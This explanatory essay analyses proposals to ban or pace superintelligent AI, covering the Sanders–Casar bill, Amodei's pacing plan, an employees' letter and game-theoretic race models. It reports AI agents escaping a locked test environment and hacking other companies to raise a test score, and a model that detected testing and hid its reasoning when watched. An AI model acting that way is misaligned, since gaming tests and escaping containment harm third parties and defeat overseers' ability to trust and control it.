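The sponsors' first definition was wider. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, included systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition might have covered a product that already existed. Axios notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the plan, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for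 AI that roughly equals human reasoning. The version introduced three weeks later requires a system to exceed humans across most domains, according to the sponsors' announcement in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency to Ban Artificial*. Someone would still have to decide which humans to compare it with, because a system can beat the average adult at most tasks long before it beats the best specialist at each.

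The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which its official summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 used about twice that, so the pause would cover even models similar in scale to the best of 2023. Stan writes that the pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president or Senate could apparently make the pause permanent by never filling the department's posts.

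After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. That ban may restrict companies sooner than the ban on superintelligence itself, because a system could have one of these abilities while falling well short of it.

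Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built anyway. It would also have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence, and the bill would make export controls part of American policy for the same purpose.

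Some AI company employees endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call he wanted "a more measured approach".

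### Why the public has to understand

A government that adopted such a law would give up some economic growth, antagonise some of its richest companies and risk falling behind a rival. Officials would be unlikely to accept these drawbacks to avert a danger they didn't believe in, and voters who didn't understand the danger would see only the drawbacks. This is why people who want a ban work so hard to explain why. The 2025 statement made strong public support a second condition for lifting the prohibition.

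In Grace's games, whether a player races depends on how likely the player thinks disaster is. A warning that raises an official's estimate from 2 percent to 20 percent can therefore change which game the official is playing, even if the technology and the rival stay the same. If the danger is real, she writes, "distribution of good information" could achieve much of what coordination would otherwise have to. If that fails, she thinks widespread disapproval could still discourage people from careers in AI research and lead separate countries to pass similar laws.

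She is optimistic about persuasion, though her evidence is thin. She has discussed the danger with taxi drivers, a make-up artist and her therapist, and found them easier to convince than intellectuals on Twitter. She suspects that many people assume somebody programmed modern AI line by line, and that they might worry more if they learned that its makers find it mysterious too. She also guesses, with little evidence by her own admission, that persuading the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown. But Amodei takes the danger seriously and builds frontier AI anyway, which suggests that persuasion alone isn't enough.

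How much the public has to understand depends on the policy. Grace observes that public dislike has held back genetic engineering even though most people don't know how it works. A vague aversion to AI could slow the whole field in the same way. But to support a ban on superintelligence that leaves ordinary AI alone, voters would have to understand why building a system that doesn't exist yet should carry a prison sentence when building the assistant on their phone should not.

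### What builds up during a pause

Barak's worry about an "overhang" applies to any pause that ends. While companies are forbidden to train larger models, manufacturers can keep making chips and researchers can keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, the companies can use all of it at once. If chips and methods together doubled the available effective computing power every year, the first model after a three-year pause could use eight times as much as the last model before it. Without the pause, the world would have had three smaller steps to learn from.

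Grace writes that steady progress makes it harder for one developer to leap ahead, and that people make better decisions when they have seen what the latest systems can do. If safety research works best on advanced models and only a limited amount of delay is possible, it might also be wiser to save that delay for later. She knows of no decisive analysis and thinks these considerations could go either way.

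Supporters of a ban can reply that there is no sudden release of progress if the limit stays in place until someone shows that the next step is safe. Aguirre's limit has no end date, and the Sanders and Casar bill replaces its pause with a system of charters. But even a permanent limit on training gets harder to enforce as forbidden systems become cheaper to build. The complete remedy is to restrict chips and research too, as Yudkowsky said in 2022. Those restrictions make the ban more effective but also much more intrusive.

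### Lives lost to delay

More capable AI could speed up medical research, so if its development is stopped, people will die of diseases that it would have cured. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this objection as soon as Sanders announced his plan. Its president, Daniel Castro, calls a ban "a profound mistake" in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), arguing that it would forgo medical breakthroughs, productivity and lower costs for families. Grace describes a more personal form of the objection. Someone who expects AI to make very long lives possible may feel that a delay of a few decades would matter little to later generations but would leave their own to die just before those advances arrive.

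Grace and Aguirre answer that most of the medical benefit doesn't require superintelligence. Grace suggests that effort could move from general systems to specialised medical ones, which might even speed up research on ageing, though she concedes that others disagree. Casar likewise says he is excited about medical breakthroughs and that the bill would leave many AI systems alone.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, to make the strongest case for speed, that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then mean 60 million deaths that could have been prevented. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so the delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, or by less if future generations count. A reduction that large is impossible if the total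 risk is below 0.75 percent, but someone who puts the risk at 50 percent, as Irving does, could easily think that a year of safety research would achieve it.

### Who would control the controllers

LeCun fears centralised control of AI more than he fears AI, and enforcing a ban would require a lot of it. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, one federal department would decide which companies may build advanced AI, see their plans in advance and rule on each release. Officials could use that authority to favour friendly companies or punish hostile ones. The drafting shows how easily this could happen. The early summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowering humanity, and a government could stretch "undermining" to cover a system that helped its critics. The announcement at the bill's introduction mentions only overthrowing the government. A worldwide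 agreement would raise the same worry on a larger scale. Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Sanders answers that the power is already concentrated in "a handful of Big Tech CEOs", whom voters can't remove. This argument has some force, particularly because superintelligence would give whoever controlled it far more power than any licensing office would have. The licensing office could still abuse its power, but the form of the limit can reduce that risk. A flat cap on computation, like Aguirre's, is the same for everyone and leaves officials little discretion, whereas charters let them judge each company separately. However, a flat cap also stops large systems that are harmless.

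### Countries outside the ban

Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. A US law has no direct force in China. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

The sponsors want other countries to follow. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that British lawmakers are seeking a similar ban and that ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws, is working with legislators in other countries. Grace adds that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, the Chinese government is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down together.

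The American pause would still begin at once, before any agreement was reached. In Grace's games, passing first makes sense for a player who thinks disaster is nearly certain or expects the rival to pass in response. Steinhauser, who is less certain of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares, has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. But the order matters less if one side has a comfortable lead. Trump says America is ahead of China "by a lot", and if he is right, the United States could stop for a while and negotiate before China caught up.

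## The case that the pace can be managed but not halted

Amodei would keep building frontier AI, but more slowly, while governments negotiate, whereas the sponsors of the American ban would stop first and negotiate afterwards. He explained how to slow down in his September 2026 essay and returned to the subject two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that if others stopped, authoritarian states would build the technology first and people would lose its benefits. He also thinks companies can make it safe, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe this.

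Two developments in the summer of 2026 persuaded Amodei that working carefully at full speed was no longer enough. First, AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and he feared that this could outpace people's ability to control it. Second, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a locked test environment. They hacked at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable agents that behave just as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

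### Three steps

In the first step of Amodei's plan, each frontier company would let outside evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems, work inside it with much the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other companies. The rest of the plan depends on this step because no company will trust a rival's promise to slow down without a way to check it.

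The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The Indian Express describes two forms the limits could take. Models could go through a series of checkpoints, each requiring proof of alignment (that the model does what people want) to match the model's abilities. Or companies could limit what goes into building a model, such as computing power or the use of AI to improve AI.

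In the November sequel, Amodei turned these ideas into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14. If a company finishes a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 12 percent, and a 60- to 90-day wait by at most 50 to 75 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

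The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei ranks the possible agreements in four levels. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. The third is a speed limit on AI self-improvement, modeled on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles. The highest is a full pause, which he considers "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

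The ladder follows from the essay's rule that an agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating would not threaten the other side's survival. A bioweapons ban probably meets the second condition, since a country that broke it would gain little military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. A full pause does not, because a secret project might give the cheater a decisive lead. Each higher level therefore needs better inspection than the one below.

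### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use the time well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use it for alignment, more careful operations inside the companies, and longer testing. He also wants progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens there.

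People outside the companies could also use the extra time to prepare. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities. For example, a hospital could fix weaknesses in its software before criminals get an AI system that can find them.

The value of a short delay depends on how close the safety work is to finishing. Suppose dangerous models are three years away. If researchers need four years to learn how to control them, a one-year delay gives them enough time. If they need two, the delay is unnecessary, and if they need fifteen, a year or two barely helps. Amodei's case assumes that the work will take slightly longer than the time available, but neither he nor anyone else can show this.

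### The employees' letter

Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from an open letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

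Leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and the signatories start from that belief. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that they want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Their reason is that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

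As Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the employees asked in July for the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". They did not call for a slowdown itself. This helps explain why so many people signed, including executives whose companies were racing one another. The letter is good evidence that worry about the pace extends well beyond a few chief executives, but weaker evidence that the signatories would accept a real delay, because they gave up little by signing.

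### How pacing differs from a ban

The 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition on its development for now, while pacing would let development continue at an adjustable speed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares pacing to "flattening the curve". He thinks a pause would be a blunder, because AI progress would later resume from a worse position, but that pacing is worth trying. However, he complains that nobody has worked out what pacing means in practice, so opponents can attack its supporters for things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that would never arrive.

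A checkpoint and a ban may be closer than they sound. If a model could pass the checkpoint only with proof of alignment, and nobody knew how to provide that proof, the checkpoint would work as a ban. Amodei expects companies to pass after a modest delay, but most people who want a ban don't expect that.

Neither policy requires anyone to switch off existing products. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building more powerful systems tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT as they do today.

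### Whether the lead is large enough to spend

A slowdown among democracies shrinks their lead over China, so Amodei wants to keep that lead as large as possible. He would block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. The New Indian Express says there is a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

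The two can be compatible. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. If American companies halve their speed, China catches up after two years, during which the American companies have made one year's worth of progress. The one-year lead has allowed a one-year delay. If export controls also cut China's speed by a quarter, China needs four years to catch up, and the same lead allows a two-year delay. These figures assume that China's progress does not depend on copying American models. If it does, an American slowdown would slow China as well, and the lead would last longer.

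Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks any such lead is much too small. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that America is nowhere near that far ahead. If he is right, a slowdown among democracies can't be enough, and the agreement with China that Amodei treats as the hardest step is essential.

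### Whether anyone can measure the thresholds

Checkpoints work only if evaluators can tell when a model becomes dangerous and whether it is safe. Rodriguez reports that in safety tests OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when the testers told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but the company released it.

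An international speed limit would be even harder to check. Satellites can count missiles, but The New Indian Express notes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could tell the difference, but the Chinese government would have to admit them to Chinese companies too, or accept some substitute.

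Supporters of pacing have partial answers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and their colleagues propose that the government define in advance the level at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. A company that crossed it would get incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI faster. This would also reduce the danger that a slowdown leaves researchers idle. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, since a government might carry it out badly. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier, but prefers pacing to a pause.

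### Who would set the pace

Rodriguez argues that competitive pressure will keep companies from slowing down unless a law requires it. She adds that the eventual rules will depend on "what voters understand and ask for". Amodei also moved towards supporting compulsory rules during 2026. In June he wrote that it was no longer enough for companies to be open about their safety practices, and that governments must do more. He also called public concern about AI justified, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

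In this plan, voters support mandatory standards, but experts and companies decide most of their content. Because legislation is slow, Amodei wants companies to start setting standards themselves and evaluators to judge whether each company meets them. He says society must have a say in how people use AI and that slowing down would leave more time for public deliberation, but none of his three steps gives citizens a vote on the pace of AI development.

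Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, wants everyday people to have a more direct role in governing AI. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she criticizes technology leaders who keep saying that "we" must decide AI's future. In a passage quoted in Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, she proposes that AI companies use their own chatbots to ask people what AI should do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and she writes that no government or broadcaster has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once.

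Landemore has long supported citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study an issue and decide on recommendations. Landemore (2023) called for global and democratic ways to govern AI that go beyond new government agencies. Her approach would let the public choose the limits that experts then apply.

Ordinary people don't need to be able to judge a training run to help decide how much risk is acceptable. Estimating the chance that a model will cause a disaster is a technical question, but experts have no special authority on whether a one percent chance is acceptable. Speed is a more serious difficulty than the public's lack of expertise, because a citizens' assembly could not meet every time a model behaved strangely. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* sensibly proposes that an assembly set limits on what officials may do in an emergency and afterwards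 review whether they acted legitimately. Consulting the public by chatbot would create a conflict of interest, because the companies would be running a survey about how tightly to regulate them.

### Whether a slowdown serves the companies that are ahead

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. The company was also about to sell shares to the public and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

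The economist George Stigler argued more generally that industries usually acquire regulation and benefit from it. A large company can afford evaluators and audits more easily than a start-up can. Amodei also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. A crackdown might protect national security, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter supporting openly released models, though the company says it has never asked for a ban on them.

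Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The company also plans to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. thezvi, who has followed Anthropic closely, thinks it sometimes does the right thing when that means giving something up, and sometimes doesn't. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after news of the November plan, so investors evidently did not expect the plan to harm the company much. They may have thought that the rules would hurt its rivals more, or that a six-week delay would hardly matter.

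A waiting period on self-improvement would do little to protect a leading company, because it most hurts the company whose new model is most useful for research. Compulsory audits are easier to abuse, so Fist and colleagues would reject any measure that risks concentrating power in a few companies. Amodei's motives also don't determine whether he is right about the danger. Some of his plan's sharpest critics want a much longer slowdown, which would hurt Anthropic far more.

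### Too little, or too much

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His fallback is close to Amodei's plan, and they disagree mainly about which approach to try first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects more fundamentally. Amodei hopes Anthropic's good practices will push its rivals to match them, but thezvi considers those practices badly inadequate and says Anthropic's success also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field but thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall.

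Others fear that even a modest slowdown is too much. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the September proposal because he wants to win the race. Amodei answers that the democracies would slow down only as far as their lead allows, and would sign no agreement with China that could leave them defenceless if China cheated.

China's government has not welcomed the plan either. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that the commerce ministry condemned Amodei's essay, which asks Washington to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment. The New Indian Express cites a model of a two-country race in which the country behind stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. By that reasoning, Amodei should do more to share evidence of the danger with Beijing. His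 essay spends one sentence on that and three paragraphs on chips. The export controls may gain time, but they also give the Chinese government a reason to see the whole proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

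## When rivals have reason to hold back

Even if Chinese officials shared Amodei's fear of a catastrophe, they might still refuse to slow down, because they could also fear being the only ones to stop. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps separate the two fears. Grace's small games showed how the danger changes a player's best move. They didn't show how confident a player must be that its rival will hold back, or what happens when voters punish a government for racing.

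### An invented example

Suppose two rivals, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to race or hold back. All the numbers here are made up. If both hold back, each gets 60 points. If one races alone, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both race, each gets 50, because both spend heavily and neither gains a lead. But if anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, and then each side gets −200 instead. The average payoffs are:

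| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Both hold | You race alone | You hold alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 60 | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| 5 percent | 60 | 85 | 9 | 37.5 |
| 20 percent | 60 | 40 | −24 | 0 |

At 5 percent this is a prisoner's dilemma. If your rival holds back, you get 85 by racing and 60 by holding back. If your rival races, you get 37.5 by racing and 9 by holding back. So both race and get 37.5 each, although they could have had 60 each if both had held back.

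If your rival holds back, racing yields 100 − 300*p* and holding back yields 60, so holding back is better once *p* passes about 13.3 percent. At 20 percent, for example, racing yields 40. But if your rival races, you still do better by racing, which yields 0 rather than −24. This is an assurance game, and both sides could get stuck racing even though both would prefer that neither race.

If a government believes that racing has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, holding back is the better choice only if it thinks its rival is at least about 55 percent likely to do the same. If it put that likelihood at 50 percent, it would race. So believing in the danger isn't enough to make a government hold back unless it also has some confidence that its rival will.

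Greater fear reduces how confident a player must be that its rival will hold back. When *p* is 15 percent, the player has to be about 84 percent sure, but when *p* is 50 percent it only has to be 12 percent sure. Warnings about AI can therefore make an agreement easier to reach even if they don't improve relations between the two sides.

If you are certain that your rival will race, racing is the better choice at any *p* below 100 percent, because the catastrophe can happen either way and holding back also loses you the race. But the example, like Grace's games, assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If one racer created a 20 percent risk and two created a 30 percent risk, racing against a racing rival would give you −25, slightly worse than the −24 from holding back.

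### When voters punish racing

Now suppose the danger is 5 percent, but the public punishes any government that races, which takes 30 points from its score. If its rival holds back, a government gets 55 points by racing and 60 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 7.5 by racing and 9 by holding back. Holding back is better in both cases, so both governments hold back without having to trust each other.

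If only one government faces the penalty, it still holds back, because 9 is better than 7.5. Its rival races and gets 85. The chance of catastrophe is still 5 percent, so public pressure has made the first country fall behind without making anyone safer. Opponents of an American slowdown fear roughly this outcome.

One-sided pressure works much better when both governments think the danger is 20 percent. The government under pressure would get 10 by racing alone and −30 if both raced, so it holds back whatever the rival does. If the rival understands this, it holds back too, because it gets 60 by holding back and 40 by racing. Public opinion in one country can then restrain both governments, as long as the other government believes in the danger and can see that the pressure is real.

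### Which game describes AI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND Corporation, models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It assumes that one of them will build AGI first. That country receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still has a probability *x* of coming first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, representing the risk of disaster.

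Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so its expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the shared cost *c*, and in an assurance game if it is smaller. For example, if coming first is worth 80 points more than coming second, and a careful country would win a quarter of the time against an accelerating rival, the gain is 20 points. Mutual caution is then stable if the shared cost exceeds 20. But in every game that Abraham and colleagues analysed, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

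Scholars disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that it is. In its model, a state's security depends on its capability relative to its rival's, so pausing alone always makes it less secure. The paper also treats strategic defeat as an immediate threat and loss of control over AI as a future one. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman start from assumptions that supporters of a race often make, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They conclude that a race would then be so likely to cause a great-power war or a loss of control that both sides should prefer to cooperate. They see a lack of trust as the obstacle to cooperation.

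*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contradicts the idea that fear helps. It finds that a higher risk does not deter racing when the winner takes nearly everything, and even widens the range of conditions in which rivals deploy a system at an expected loss. Since the catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, its size does not affect the choice between deploying and delaying. A player in the invented example who is certain that the rival will race is in a similar position. The argument is less convincing when either side can wait and see whether the other waits too.

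### When one rival is ahead

The United States and China are probably not equals in AI, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how a lead changes the incentives. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

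They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Whether restraint makes sense then depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. By their formulas, a joint pause between two well-informed equals in a winner-takes-all contest becomes stable once a catastrophe counts as about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing alone makes sense only when that ratio reaches about 8.9. If the loser would still keep 30 percent of the prize, a joint pause becomes stable at about 0.8, so anything that improves the loser's outcome also makes restraint easier.

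If one state has a lead large enough that it would win 88 percent of the time when both behave alike, it pauses even against a racing rival once the figure passes about 1.4, because it is likely to win anyway. The state behind pauses only once the figure reaches about 3.6, even if the leader is already pausing. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while its rival races to overtake it. If the United States has such a lead, China has more reason to exploit an American pause, and China would have to fear a catastrophe more than the United States does before both paused.

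### How much safety to give up

In practice, developers who race also choose how many precautions to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the best-known model of that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), when advanced AI was still a remote prospect.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care which team succeeds if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1.

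Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is

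1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

When *µ* is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams face a 50 percent chance of disaster and five teams face 80 percent. Halving enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five. A higher *µ* also reduces the risk, because skill then matters more to who wins and a team gains less by skimping on precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, share discoveries and agree on common aims. Merging doesn't always help, however. If each team knows only its own skill, the weak teams take the risks, and when skill matters a lot, having more teams makes a weak one less likely to win.

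Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race in this model more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and *µ* equal to 2, the risk of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 33 percent if each knows its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows it is only slightly ahead has to keep its safety level low, or its rival would gain by skimping on safety to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, for instance, its safety level can be no higher than 0.3. When enmity is low and skill matters little, though, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

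### Whether openness helps

This result seems to count against Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, since the evaluators would reveal how far along each company was. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The difference is that teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't respond to one another, whereas the two firms in the newer model can speed up or slow down at any time.

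In this model, safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, a fraction of the top speed of AI development. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrink at a smaller rate *β* as its rival's AI improves. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the risk of disaster per unit of time is below this figure, they race. When it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two figures, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable, much as in an assurance game.

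If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research advances at half the top speed of AI, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Raising the speed of safety research to three quarters of AI's top speed halves both cutoffs. Firms will then keep pace with safety at a lower level of risk, because they give up less by doing so.

A firm can also hide its progress until it releases a model and use the delay to race in secret. If safety advances at half the firms' full speed and the delay is six months, a cheating firm can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, firms keep pacing themselves only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators.

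The newer model seems closer to the present situation, because AI companies release new systems every few months and watch one another's releases. The older model may become more relevant if a single final advance would decide the outcome, since nobody could respond afterwards.

The speed of detection matters for states too. In a model from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state that breaks an AI agreement has about an even chance of winning the resulting race if its rival finds out at once, and a much better chance otherwise. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing, a state with an even chance of winning does worse on average by cheating whenever there is any risk of catastrophe. With a 90 percent chance of winning, it does better by cheating unless that risk is above 44 percent.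 How quickly inspectors could detect a violation is mostly a technical question about verification.

Detection isn't enough if the firms doubt each other's rationality. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, examines how strongly each firm believes that its rival is rational. When that belief is weak, every equilibrium (a combination of strategies that neither firm wants to change alone) ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. Even with good monitoring, each firm would prefer to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

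### How a state could show that it means it

In the invented example, a government at 20 percent risk needs to raise its rival's confidence to about 55 percent. Announcing good intentions won't do much, because a government planning to cheat would announce the same thing. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they have less reason to attack before the United States gets such AI. That promise concerns using AI rather than slowing its development, but in both cases a rival has to distinguish a sincere government from one that is pretending.

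Governments usually try to reassure rivals about their intentions with costly signals. One method is to make it harder for themselves to back out, for example with a public promise that would damage their reputation if they broke it. Another is to spend resources they can't get back. Patell and Guest think such spending is a poor signal here, because an aggressive state would be at least as willing to do it. Such a state has even more to gain from being left alone until it can dominate everyone.

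They see more promise in costs that a state recovers by keeping its word. The United States could place many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips, whether or not American voters cared about a broken promise to a foreign rival.

All these signals face two difficulties. A state that gains overwhelming power may stop caring about its reputation or a warehouse of chips, so a loss that looks large today might not restrain it later. Its intentions can also change if a new president doesn't share the aims of the one who made the promise. A state could try to make the forbidden act impossible, for instance by building AI that refuses to help with it. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and a rival would also need to know that no secret system existed.

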